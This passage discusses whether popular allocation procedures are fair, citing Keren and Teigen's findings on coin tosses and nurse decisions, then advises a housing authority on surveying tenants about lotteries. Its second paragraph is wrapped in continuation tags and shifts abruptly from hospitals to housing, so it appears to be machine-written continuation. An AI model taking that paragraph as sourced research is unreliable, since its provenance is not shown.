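But a popular procedure isn't necessarily fair. When Keren and Teigen asked participants which of four methods was fairest, 26% chose letting a nurse decide, although a nurse can have favorites. People could also accept a rigged draw if they believed it was honest. Conversely, Keren and Teigen consider a coin toss the most sensible way to settle the hospital cases in which most of their participants rejected it.

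The authority should therefore use surveys to learn what tenants will object to, and decide on other grounds whether a draw is fair. It should survey tenants before anyone knows who has won. The survey should describe the actual draw, because tenants who agree to "an equal chance" may still object when a dispatcher flips a coin.
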